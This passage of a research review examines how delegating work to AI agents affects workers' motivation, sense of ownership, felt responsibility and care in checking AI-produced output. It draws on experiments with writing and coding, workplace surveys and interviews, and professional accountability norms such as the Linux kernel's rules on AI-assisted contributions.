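Shin and Grant's laboratory experiment resembles the second row, without the AI, and there the loss did disappear. Both explanations could still be partly right. As well as the shift in expectations, Liu and colleagues suggest that people gave up because those who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. But the remedies differ. An analyst who has lost confidence might benefit from evidence that they can still catch errors the agent misses, while one who finds checking dull compared with the work they just did might do better to check the report the next morning.

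### Passive use, collaborative use and planning first

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people who collaborated with the AI felt about as much ownership, self-efficacy and meaning as people who wrote manually, and they mostly avoided the later drop in satisfaction. A follow-up survey of 270 people showed similar patterns for tasks other than writing.

According to the researchers' abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, the "collaborative" participants wrote a draft first and then used AI to refine it, so they had already done most of the task before using AI. The experiment therefore shows that people keep the psychological benefits of writing if they write, but it is less informative about people who direct an AI closely and draft nothing themselves. An analyst who drafted thirty pages before opening the agent would keep those benefits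 too, but would still have done most of the work.

Other studies find that how people use AI matters, but most let participants choose how to use it. UDLAP's *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence* describes research in which 1,923 workers in the United States and Canada used AI for tasks such as planning a salary negotiation. Those who accepted its answers with little change were less confident in their own reasoning and felt less ownership of their ideas, while those who edited, questioned or rejected its suggestions were more confident. Confidence could be the cause of how they used AI, since overruling it takes some confidence.

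In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. After the AI was removed, this group skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for people who had asked for hints and 7% for people who never had AI. The groups had solved and skipped similar numbers of problems in a test beforehand, so those who took the answers weren't obviously weaker or less willing at the start. But that test had only three easy problems, and the groups may have differed in ways it didn't reveal.

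AI can also make work more enjoyable without any apparent downside. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking for information. They enjoyed learning more and scored higher on a test they took without AI. A week later, the gain in scores had lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them, but students chose how to use it, so this comparison isn't randomized. SDT would predict the greater enjoyment if the AI took over the drudgery and left students better able to understand the topic.

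Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, did randomize it. On the first day, 285 students had 105 minutes to write a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second day they wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, in one of three ways:

- *Human Confirmation.* The AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited the story. The student could only accept or reject its output, and the instructions forbade offering any ideas.
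- *Human Creativity.* The student came up with the idea and the outline without AI. The AI then drafted and edited the story, and the student accepted or rejected what it wrote.
- *Copilot.* The student and the AI worked together at every stage.

These closely match the three ways the analyst could produce the market report: passive use, planning the report and having the AI draft it, and collaborative use.

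Students who could only confirm reported the worst experience. On a seven-point scale, their rating of the writing process's flexibility fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, while the other two groups showed no comparable decline. They also rated the AI's help lower, although they credited it with more of the story. In an essay about the experience, one student described feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

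The statistical support for this is mixed. The fall in flexibility was significant within the Human Confirmation group, but Hosanagar and Ahn found no significant difference between groups in how much flexibility changed. The within-group fall is weaker evidence because everyone wrote without AI first and may have been tired or less curious by the second day.

The findings about pride come from 270 of the students' essays, which a language model coded for ten themes, with a human checking a fifth of them. Students in the Human Confirmation group expressed less pride in their stories than the other two groups combined (*p* = 0.0052) and less sense of partnership with the AI (*p* = 0.0025). With ten themes tested, one may well look significant by chance, so the usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The partnership result meets this threshold, but the pride result narrowly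 misses it. The groups differed less clearly in how often students complained of losing authorship, the theme closest to psychological ownership.

The students may also have been less proud because their stories were worse. From the first day to the second, raters' quality scores changed less favorably under Human Confirmation than under Copilot, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. This might help explain why only confirming the AI's output left these students dissatisfied, while copying it left Lee and colleagues' professionals more satisfied than writing did. AI writes short work emails well, but ChatGPT 3.5 wrote 1,000-word stories rather badly. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to persist as models improve, because people want to exercise agency and judgment. But if satisfaction depends largely on the quality of the result, better models will make passive use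 more satisfying, and people will have less reason to give it up.

The students who only planned expressed about as much pride as those who collaborated throughout, with no significant difference. This is consistent with both SDT and ownership theory, since planning requires judgment and makes the main idea one's own. All three groups took about the same time overall, so for the analyst, planning is a more realistic alternative to passive use than drafting the whole report first.

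## How automation changes engagement in real jobs

In the experiments so far, people used AI for minutes or hours, usually on tasks that researchers had chosen. A real job includes many tasks, some of which people are glad to lose, and lasts long enough for them to get used to a new tool or grow tired of it. Studies of working life can capture this, but they rarely randomly assign people to use AI, so they are worse at showing cause and effect. Their results also conflict.

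### What robots did to meaning and autonomy

Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, were the first to study how industrial robots affect meaningful work and SDT's three needs. They combined surveys of workers from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on the number of robots per 10,000 workers in 14 industries across 20 European countries. Companies may buy robots for reasons that also make their jobs worse, such as falling sales. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate changes in robot use unrelated to such reasons.

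They estimate that doubling the number of robots per worker reduces how meaningful people find their work by 0.9% and their autonomy by 1%. From 2005 to 2020, robot density rose by an average of 389%. Their Brookings article, *Robots make your work less meaningful*, puts the resulting losses at 3.4% for meaning, 4% for autonomy, 2.7% for competence and 1.3% for relatedness, although the results for competence and relatedness are less robust. The loss of meaning affects whole industries but is small for each worker. Scores had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a loss of 3.4% is about 1.7 points, or 0.17 standard deviations.

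Autonomy in this study means discretion over the order, speed and methods of one's work, which is closer to control in ownership theory than to autonomy in SDT. Robots may therefore have weakened one source of workers' feeling that the work is their own, whether or not their need for autonomy was left unmet.

People who did repetitive tasks accounted for the entire loss of autonomy. Those who worked with computers, and so probably controlled or programmed the machines, lost no autonomy, and their competence and relatedness seemed to improve. But they lost about as much meaning as everyone else. This is hard to explain with SDT, because people whose needs were still met should have kept more of their sense of meaning. However, the study may have been unable to detect a modest difference between the groups, and the results for competence and relatedness were uncertain.

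Fear of losing one's job might explain some of the lost meaning, but earlier findings on its importance are mixed. Nikolova and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which fear of replacement by machines reduced job satisfaction, and another, using American and European data, that pointed to monotony and a lack of meaning instead. Their own data describe industries rather than individuals, so some survey respondents may never have worked near a robot. They also say it is unclear whether their findings apply to generative AI, which affects more highly skilled work.

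### The tasks that people keep

The same machine can make one person's job better and a colleague's worse. Nikolova and colleagues describe a case study by Barrett and colleagues of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs:

- *Pharmacists* got the medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting and more sociable.
- *Assistants* had previously selected the medicines and brought them to the pharmacist. Now they loaded the robot, which told them where to put each item, and their knowledge of the shelves became useless.
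- *Technicians* had done much the same work as the assistants. But the robot often broke down and only they had permission to repair it, so they gained skill and status.

Psychologists who study work design conclude from cases like this that a technology's effect on motivation depends on which tasks it leaves to people and how much say they have in the change. People have more opportunity to feel competent when a machine does the routine work and leaves them the difficult problems, and less when it does the difficult part. Pilots of highly automated aircraft, for instance, can lose their manual flying skills for lack of practice.

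The pharmacy's rules, as well as its robot, affected how the assistants felt about their work. Some assistants knew how to fix the robot, and they might have felt more as the technicians did if the hospital had allowed them to fix it. An employer that introduces AI agents makes similar decisions. It could have the analyst interview clients and decide what to argue in a report, or do little more than upload files and approve the result.

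### Surveys that favor AI

Some surveys of office workers link AI use to a better experience of work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* followed 360 full-time employees in China, most of them in information technology or finance. They reported how often they used AI, rated how meaningful and engaging their work was two weeks later, and rated their well-being at work two weeks after that. People who used AI more reported greater well-being, and their higher ratings of meaning and engagement statistically accounted for the connection.

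*Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (Sun, Hu and Su, 2026) surveyed 516 Chinese knowledge workers on a similar schedule. Those who collaborated more with AI reported more engagement later. They also found their work more meaningful and felt more confident that they could be creative.

These results seem to contradict the first link in the chain, if delegation is supposed to leave people's needs unmet. But neither survey can show that anyone became more engaged. The researchers asked about engagement only once, after asking about AI, so they don't know how engaged people were beforehand. Enthusiastic employees may try more new tools. Everyone in both samples already used AI. The survey of 360 employees also asked how often they "proactively" turned to it, so a high score for AI use partly measures initiative.

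The association with well-being is also small, and the published figures are inconsistent. The paper's correlation table gives −0.178 for AI use and well-being, but the regressions show a positive effect. Two rows of the table were probably swapped. If so, the correlation would be 0.137, which fits the regressions well but means that AI use accounts for only about 2% of the differences in well-being.

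In the same survey, AI use had no significant indirect benefit for people who scored low on the quality of their collaboration with AI. This doesn't clearly show that collaborative use is better than passive use, because the survey measured collaboration by how far AI participates in a person's decisions and problem-solving. An analyst who let the agent decide everything could score highly. The researchers explain their results with SDT, but they didn't measure autonomy, competence or relatedness.

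### Software engineers over six months

Asking the same people the same questions twice is a better way to detect change. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers this way in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. All of them already used AI. By the second survey, 70% of respondents used it for personal projects as well as at work, so many of them were probably willing users.

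Both times, 84% said AI made them more productive. But the share who said it had made their experience worse in at least one respect rose from 14% to 27%, an increase of about a dozen people. The most common complaint was about flow, which the survey defined as being able to work seamlessly and concentrate without interruption. One engineer reported less time "in the zone" because they had to switch between tasks more often.

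On average, engineers still said that AI had improved their flow and reduced their mental effort. These ratings fell slightly over the six months, but not by a statistically significant amount. The speed and usefulness of the feedback they got while working improved significantly. So the study shows that a growing minority was unhappy with some aspect of working with AI, but it doesn't show that engineers in general had stopped enjoying it.

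Changes in experience also had no significant correlation with changes in perceived productivity. An employer that asks only whether AI helps people get more done could therefore miss a decline in how the work feels. But 82% of the engineers were using a different combination of tools by the second survey, so some may have been reacting to a new product rather than growing tired of AI. The most common tools, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, were also far less capable than the agents of late 2026, which can take over much more of an engineer's work.

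### When AI takes over the craft

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) shows much clearer losses. The researchers interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, which they call SoftHouse, about a year after it began promoting AI. Many used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and some had automated whole sequences of tasks. The table covers two of the costs and shows how many people in each role described each one.

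| Role | Less meaning or satisfaction | Disrupted professional identity |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Architects | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Testers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Senior managers | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The engineers had thought of themselves as people who write code, and AI now wrote much of it. One said that "the final product feels like something I didn't make anymore". Another had been proud of navigating code quickly and using keyboard shortcuts well, skills that no longer mattered much. One tester, by contrast, liked working with AI because it found gaps in her tests and left the judgment to her. Alami and colleagues suggest that the harm depends less on using AI than on whether it replaces the work in which people use their skill. The hospital pharmacy fits this explanation too.

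People could also have mixed feelings about the same tool. An architect was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes, but complained that AI was taking away the fun parts and had turned him into a "prompt monkey".

These interviews are the closest match to the complaint that AI-assisted work doesn't feel like one's own, but they can't establish how common that complaint is. The researchers set out to find psychological costs and asked people about their concerns, and the table counts anyone who made even one relevant remark. Nineteen of the 21 had worked in software for at least ten years, so they had more of an established craft to lose than a newcomer would. The managers' answers may be too favorable, because one of the five ran the company's AI program.

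The interviews also can't separate the second link in the chain from the third. Alami and colleagues treat a weaker sense of ownership as part of losing meaning and satisfaction, so it isn't surprising that the two occurred together. All ten engineers were anxious about being accountable for AI-written code, which suggests they hadn't become indifferent to it.

Frenzel-Piasentin, Finze and Kosok (2026), in *You Don't Have To Use What The AI Suggests*, held focus groups with knowledge workers from different industries and used SDT to analyze what they said. AI both supported and undermined all three needs. It made people more productive and helped them learn, but it could make them dependent on it or lead them to lose skills. It helped people communicate and collaborate, but it caused friction and made some feel less connected to others.

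People can perform well with AI without feeling that they have mastered the work. The researchers use the term "competence authenticity" for this problem, which is only implicit in the other studies. An analyst might know that their reports have improved and still not feel better at writing them. The 84% of engineers who felt more productive may therefore not all have felt more competent. This matters because SDT's predictions depend on feeling competent.

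### Chosen and imposed use

The workplace evidence fits SDT's prediction that people are more motivated when they use AI willingly, but supports it only weakly. Factory workers, who rarely decide whether their employer buys robots, lost autonomy and meaning. The Chinese employees who reported the most AI use also reported greater well-being, and some of them had turned to AI on their own initiative. But the two groups also differed in technology, jobs and countries, and were studied with different methods, so we can learn little about the effect of choice by comparing them.

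SoftHouse falls somewhere in between. It didn't require anyone to use AI, and some of its clients prohibited commercial AI tools. But it appointed "AI ambassadors", talked about AI constantly in company meetings and had people assess themselves on a five-level scale, aiming to move them to the upper levels. A test manager said that the measuring felt uncomfortable and that news of layoffs probably made people use AI out of fear. In SDT, that motive would count as external regulation, even though the company described its approach as voluntary.

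Alami and colleagues attribute the engineers' loss of meaning to AI taking over the coding, and conclude that the company's campaign made the psychological costs worse, so pressure doesn't seem to be the main cause. They found these costs at every level of AI use and saw little opposition to AI itself. One of the engineers who had automated the most said he found it hard to separate himself from his work, and that writing code had been part of who he was. These findings are consistent with SDT's claim that enough autonomy can't make up for losing competence. Ownership theory explains them just as well, since even a willing user puts less of themselves into code that an agent writes.

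None of these studies isolates the effect of choice. A company could test it by giving all its analysts the same agent, letting a randomly chosen half decide which tasks to hand over, and having the agent do those same tasks for the other half. If choice protects motivation, the analysts who chose should enjoy their work more, even though the agent does the same amount for both groups.

### Whether AI is taking the enjoyable tasks

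Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found signs that AI might take over the interesting parts of work and leave people the dull ones, the opposite of what people often expect. They asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on 33 questions about meaning, freedom, happiness and similar qualities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation.

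The researchers measured each task's exposure to AI with an index based on AI patents. They counted a task as exposed if it was in the top quarter of the index, which meant that current or near-future AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up. Among tasks done on a computer, the exposed ones scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact, relationship building and social connection. If AI took over the exposed tasks, people might therefore lose autonomy but spend more of their working day with others.

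The differences could be small, since Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the workers' by an average of 1.1 points, although the workers disagreed with each other nearly as much. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a shared stereotype about which jobs are creative would not. When the researchers used only the human ratings, they still found the results for happiness and freedom, but not the one for creativity.

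Workers may also still be doing the tasks that the study counts as exposed. A patent shows that someone has invented a way for a machine to do a task, but employers may not be using it. Even if they are, the worker may keep part of the task. For example, the study counts an art director's basic layout design as exposed. AI could produce the final layout, or it could suggest ten rough ones and leave the director the pleasure of choosing and developing the best.

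When people can choose what to delegate, they seem to keep the work they enjoy. Vella and Blincoe cite a survey in which developers were most likely to delegate tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least, and least likely to delegate new features, which they enjoyed most. One engineer at SoftHouse began each day by coding without AI to maintain his skills, and this also let him keep part of the work that had defined him. People may not be able to keep doing this if their employer expects everyone to work as fast as the fastest AI user.

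To show that AI takes away enjoyable work, researchers would have to follow people before and after their employer introduced it. A widely quoted 2024 preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, appeared to do this, but MIT has since asked for its withdrawal. The preprint, by the MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, reported that materials scientists became less satisfied with their jobs once AI took over much of the work of coming up with new materials. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says the university made the request after reviewing concerns about the paper's integrity. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* quotes MIT as having "no confidence in the veracity of the research". The preprint and articles that rely on it are therefore not evidence that AI reduces scientists' satisfaction.

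### Why these studies can disagree with experiments

After using AI, people in the experiments often found the next unaided task more boring or felt less capable of it, whereas the Chinese surveys found greater well-being among frequent users. Self-selection could produce this difference even if AI has the same effect in both settings. Experiments include people who would never have chosen to use AI, but surveys of regular users may miss people who dislike it, because they use it rarely or have stopped.

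The surveys also rely on the same person to answer every question, a weakness of much workplace research on SDT. Waiting two weeks between questionnaires reduces the influence of a passing mood, but not that of a lasting trait such as optimism.

The boredom seen in experiments could fade over time as employees learn which tasks to delegate and stop comparing every unaided task with an AI-assisted one. But some losses might appear only after months, as skills weaken or the novelty wears off. In Vella and Blincoe's study, no engineer who began with a complaint about their experience was fully positive six months later, which is some evidence of this slower decline.

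The most important difference may be that experiments usually measure how people feel about one task, while surveys measure how they feel about the whole job. Suppose an agent takes over the analyst's expense claims, meeting notes and formatting, and also writes the market report. The analyst could find work more engaging because three chores are gone, and still care less about the report than before. A survey would record the increased engagement, but whether the analyst finds the error on page 19 may depend on how they feel about the report.

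## Whether people feel less responsible for work they disown

The fourth link in the chain is the prediction that people feel less responsible for work as their motivation falls. An analyst who cares less about a report, though, might still feel at fault for a wrong figure in it. Experiments find that people feel less responsible for work they did with AI. But developers who feel this way are still willing to answer for the code, and people who imagine a serious error blame themselves more if their teammate was an AI than if it was a human.

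### Three results that point in different directions

In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) had 138 people complete a writing task, either manually or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant reported less control over the text, less investment in it and less knowledge of it, which are the three routes to ownership. They also felt that the text matched their sense of themselves less well, and they felt less ownership of it and less responsibility for it. The researchers concluded that the lower ownership explained the lower responsibility. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Mayer, Schlögl and Castello (2026) also found significant differences in felt responsibility between writing with and without AI, but this was only a pilot study.

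In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) compared programming with minimal AI help, with substantial AI suggestions and with code written completely by AI. Each of the 30 participants experienced all three. The more the AI contributed, the less they felt that the code belonged to them. They also felt less responsible for it once the AI gave more than minimal help, though they always felt some responsibility. They became less comfortable claiming ownership in front of technical reviewers. But they said they were just as willing to describe how they had made the code and to accept accountability for production systems, the software that real users depend on.

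Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the reverse, with people assigning more responsibility to a worker whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. An internal audit then held the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't indicate which teammate had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. In the first study, they imagined being the employee and gave themselves 47.8 points with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. The difference was roughly 9 to 14 points in the other three studies. It appeared for both minor filing errors and falsified records, and whether people were judging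 themselves or someone else.

### Why mediation analysis doesn't settle the cause

Rose and colleagues report that ownership "fully mediates" the effect of AI on responsibility. A mediation analysis splits an effect into a part that passes through some third variable, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Here the mediator is ownership, and the analysis estimates four numbers:

- *c* is the total effect of AI assistance on responsibility.
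- *a* is the effect of AI assistance on ownership.
- *b* is how much more responsible people feel for each extra point of ownership, when comparing people who worked in the same way.
- *c′* is the difference that AI assistance makes to responsibility among people with equal ownership.

In the simplest linear model, *c* = *a* × *b* + *c′*. Researchers call the mediation "full" if *a* × *b* clearly differs from zero and *c′* does not.

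The experiment gives good estimates of *a* and *c* because the researchers controlled who used the assistant. But they didn't control how much ownership people felt, so *b* is only a correlation. Suppose AI lowers ownership by 2 points and separately lowers responsibility by 1 point, because people think the AI made some of the mistakes. Suppose also that ownership has no influence on responsibility, but conscientious people score higher on both, so each extra point of ownership goes with an extra half point of responsibility. The analysis then gives *a* × *b* = −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is the whole effect, and *c′* = 0. This is full mediation, even though raising people's ownership would not change how responsible they feel.

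Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains the problem with two calculus students, one of whom was randomly assigned weekly quizzes. If both studied for the same number of hours, the one without quizzes must have had another reason to study, such as a love of math, and is likely to do better on the exam. Comparing people with the same level of the mediator (here, hours studied) therefore brings back the differences that randomization had removed. Similarly, someone who used AI and still felt as much ownership as a person who wrote alone is probably unusual, and may be unusually conscientious.

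The word "fully" also overstates the result. It means that the researchers didn't detect a direct effect, but an experiment with 138 people can easily miss one. Even in a simple comparison between two groups of 69, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly half a standard deviation or larger. Responsibility could also lead to feelings of ownership, since Pierce and colleagues expected people to develop ownership of things they are responsible for.

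A better test would change how much ownership people feel without changing how much the AI contributes, and measure responsibility separately from ownership. The personalized suggestions in *Who Owns the Text?* came close, but that study counted responsibility as part of ownership. Rose and colleagues' explanation also links ownership directly to responsibility, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that motivation comes between the two, as it would in the chain.

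### How the results fit together

Much of the conflict disappears when one looks at what people rated and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | What people rated | Comparison | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | How responsible they felt | Writing without AI | Lower |
| Seo and colleagues | How responsible they felt | Less help from AI | Lower |
| Seo and colleagues | Willingness to accept accountability | Less help from AI | About the same |
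| Nyilasy and colleagues | Share of responsibility for an imagined error | A human teammate | Higher |

People can feel less responsible when working with an AI than when working alone, as in Rose and colleagues' experiment, and still take a larger share of the responsibility than they would with a human teammate, as in the bank scenarios. Suppose the analyst rates responsibility for a report from 0 to 10. Working alone, they give themselves a 9. With a colleague, they give each person a 6, so their share is half. With an AI, they still give themselves a 6 but give the AI only a 3, so their share is two thirds.

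Nyilasy and colleagues give a similar explanation. Their participants thought the AI was less free to make its own choices, which made it a less plausible target for blame. (The researchers call this freedom "perceived autonomy", meaning independence from constraints, which is different from the need for autonomy in SDT.) In the one study that measured it, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which AI raised the human's share. This is another mediation analysis, so it has the same weakness as the one about ownership. The researchers found evidence against two other explanations, that people took the blame because AI threatened their self-worth or because they thought it had less of a mind.

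The bank scenarios also can't show what happens when people disown their work, because the participants only imagined a team and had no text or decision of their own to feel attached to. In the first study, their answers varied more with an AI teammate than with a human one (a standard deviation of 33 points compared with 24), so people seem to disagree about how much an AI can be blamed.

Participants in the bank scenarios assigned responsibility after an audit had found the error, but the analyst decides whether to read page 19 while everything still looks fine. Taking the blame when the client calls is honorable, but blame can improve the checking only if the analyst expects it beforehand and reads more carefully as a result.

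Camargo asks whether people would attribute AI-written code in the same way after a success as after a failure. A little evidence suggests they wouldn't. Nderemani (2026), in *When Some Use AI and Some Don’t*, surveyed students and professionals who had used AI in group projects. Of the 29 who gave valid responses, 16 (55%) said they took personal responsibility when AI-assisted work went wrong, but only 4 (14%) claimed personal credit when it went well. This is surprising, because people usually prefer credit to blame, and it suggests that they can feel answerable for work without feeling like its author. But the sample is tiny, and it is easier to accept blame in a survey than in front of a client.

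Accepting blame isn't always right, either. Camargo mentions Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for cases where people blame a nearby human who had little control over what went wrong. The participants in the bank scenarios accepted extra responsibility even though nothing in the story suggested they had made the mistake. So a person's willingness to take the blame is poor evidence that they could have prevented the error.

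### The norm that the submitter answers for the code

The steady commitment in Seo and colleagues' experiment probably reflects a professional norm. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 90% of the developers who used coding agents, and 94% of those who didn't, agreed that a developer should be as accountable for an agent's defective code as for their own.

Some projects have turned the norm into a rule. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* says that only a human, not an AI agent, may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule came out of a 2025 meeting of the project's maintainers. Sasha Levin, who had pushed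 for it, promised to write it down but didn't commit to enforcing it.

Developers can share this norm and still check very different amounts. Ververs and colleagues quote the four prominent programmers whose 2025 writing they analyzed:

- Armin Ronacher still reviews every line and treats each one "as my responsibility, judged as if I wrote it myself".
- Mitchell Hashimoto asks people never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review.
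- Simon Willison calls it "a dereliction of duty" to send colleagues huge, untested changes.
- Peter Steinberger admits that "most code I don't read". He knows how the parts of the system fit together, and says that this is usually enough.

Ververs and colleagues count all four as taking ownership of the outcome, with Steinberger doing so at the level of the whole system. Working at that level may be sensible for an expert, especially when the agent is reliable. But it means we can infer little about whether someone would read page 19 from whether they accept the norm.

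The norm also doesn't stop people from submitting work they haven't checked. Willison was complaining about something he kept seeing. The Linux document says maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes", and tells AI assistants to state what they couldn't build or test. Neither source shows how common this is. People who submit unchecked work may never have accepted the norm, or may accept it in principle but ignore it when they are in a hurry.

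### Owning the duty without owning the text

SDT suggests that a norm could lead people to take care without a feeling of ownership if they follow it out of identified regulation, meaning that they follow it because they think correct work matters. A pharmacist doesn't need to feel that a doctor's prescription is theirs to check it. The analyst could likewise feel that the report belongs to the AI but that getting the client's figures right is their own job.

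Some students seem to be in this position. Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied a course in which pairs of students had a week to build an application with coding agents. The target was 100,000 lines of code, far more than they could write by hand. Of the 33 students who answered a survey, 9 (27%) agreed that the code was truly theirs, but 17 (52%) felt responsible for its defects. At least eight students therefore felt responsible for defects in code they didn't agree was truly theirs. One student, who may have been among them, wrote, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer".

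This is evidence against the strong version of the fourth link, in which people who don't feel that work is theirs stop feeling responsible for it. It is less clear why these students felt responsible. The course expected them to answer for what the agents produced, and the assignment counted for 30% of the grade. Some may have cared about users who would run into the defects, and others about their grades. SDT would predict better checking from those who cared about users, but the survey doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

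Bartsch, Lother and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability*, offer some support for the idea that a sense of duty can work without enforcement. In open-source AI projects, where nobody employs most contributors or can discipline them, developers' sense of accountability for their code was associated with higher code quality, but it also discouraged them from taking part. A firm that stresses responsibility might therefore get more careful reports but find that its analysts avoid the riskier assignments. The association doesn't establish that accountability improved the code, since better programmers may be more willing to answer for their code.

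Seo and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the professional norm fully replaces the feeling. If it did, their participants' felt responsibility should have held up as well as their commitment did, but it fell. The commitment they stated was also about production systems, and in an experiment they didn't have to act on it. They might act differently with a real system, a deadline and an agent that is usually right.

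People who feel responsible for work may still lack the knowledge to fix it. Of the 17 students who felt responsible for defects, six said they couldn't modify the code without the agent. In the whole class, the median student had read only 30% of the generated code before submitting it, and 58% of students said they couldn't explain it to a colleague. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) valued authorship and accountability partly because people who know code deeply feel able to fix it faster when something breaks.

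More ownership wouldn't necessarily solve this. Pinto and colleagues found that in 10 of 14 pairs of students, the one who had submitted more of the changes felt more ownership of the code. But the students who submitted more didn't report knowing the code significantly better than their partners did. Directing an agent may make work feel more like one's own without making it more familiar. An analyst could feel attached to the report and responsible for it, but still not know it well enough to notice that the revenue on page 19 is from the wrong year.

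## Whether people check work less carefully when it feels less theirs

How an analyst feels about a report matters to the client only if it affects whether someone catches an error, such as a wrong revenue figure. The whole claim depends on this effect, but it is the part researchers have tested least. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure both how much people feel an AI's output is theirs and how many errors they catch in it. A few studies come close, but each lacks a proper measure of either ownership or checking.

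### The nearest evidence

The closest result comes from the students who built applications with coding agents. Pinto and colleagues asked 33 of them how much of the agent's code they had read before submitting it, and how much they felt the code was theirs. The answers correlated at 0.43, so students who had read more tended to feel more ownership. With only 33 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

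The reading may have come before the feeling of ownership, since getting to know something is one way people come to feel it is theirs. Joshi and Vogel cite a study in which people felt more ownership of a text when they worked the AI's suggestions into it by hand than when the software inserted them automatically, apparently because of the extra work.

Confidence could also explain the correlation between reading and ownership. Students' ownership of the code correlated more strongly with their belief in their own programming ability (0.57) than with how much they had read. A good programmer can read an agent's code easily and may also feel more in command of the project. Pinto and colleagues don't report how closely reading and confidence were related. If that correlation was 0.5, the one between reading and ownership would be only about 0.20 among equally confident students. Confidence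 and ownership also seem to be connected in *Optimized but Unowned*, where people with little belief in their own abilities lost the most ownership when AI wrote their goals.

The students' answers about reading may also be unreliable. Pinto and colleagues found that students' feelings about their work had statistically significant correlations with other things the students reported in 16 of 21 comparisons, but with data from the project records in none of 15. Students' estimates of how much code they had contributed were also unrelated to the amounts declared in their own submissions. Some of the link between reading and ownership may therefore reflect how students like to describe themselves. One student who had read none of the code still felt that it was theirs and claimed 70% of the ideas.

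Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes a much larger experiment with random assignment. The researchers showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands three slogans encouraging the public to drink more water. They told half that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI software had. Everyone could then suggest a slogan of their own, and about 26% did. The AI label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly an eighth, and made the task feel slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations.

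So people may volunteer less effort when they think AI has already done the creative part. But the participants were writing something new, not looking for mistakes, and the slogans were someone else's in both groups. Participants also rated the same slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, so a person can evidently think less of AI's work and still do less to improve it. An analyst might likewise assume that an agent's report is mediocre and never open the competitor's accounts to check.

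### Students who stopped judging the output

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 senior software students who had spent a semester building a web application in teams, and held focus groups with eight of the teams. Some students had stopped checking the AI's work. They let it make design decisions and then accepted code they couldn't evaluate. When they got stuck in that code, they relied on AI even more. They described feeling ashamed, frustrated and disconnected from their work.

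The researchers explain this with SDT. In their view, deadlines that students couldn't control undermined their autonomy, and working beside an AI that seemed to know more than they did undermined their competence. Students who had wanted to learn ended up working only to pass, which would be a move from identified to external regulation. This interpretation is plausible, but it comes from the researchers, not the students. The researchers chose the theory after identifying their main themes and didn't use a validated measure of motivation.

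In this account, students gave up their judgment first and felt disconnected afterwards, which left them with less reason to start judging again. If that is right, poor checking and weak ownership reinforce each other, and a researcher who measured both at the end of the semester would find them together but could not tell which came first.

Some students recovered, and they seem to have lacked knowledge at least as much as motivation. One team accepted whatever the AI produced until the project "failed spectacularly" just before a deadline. The members then spent three hours watching tutorials on their software framework, and only afterwards concluded that the AI couldn't handle the framework on its own. Between the two phases of the project, the teachers also relaxed the deadlines and taught a class on working with AI, so it is hard to say what helped most.

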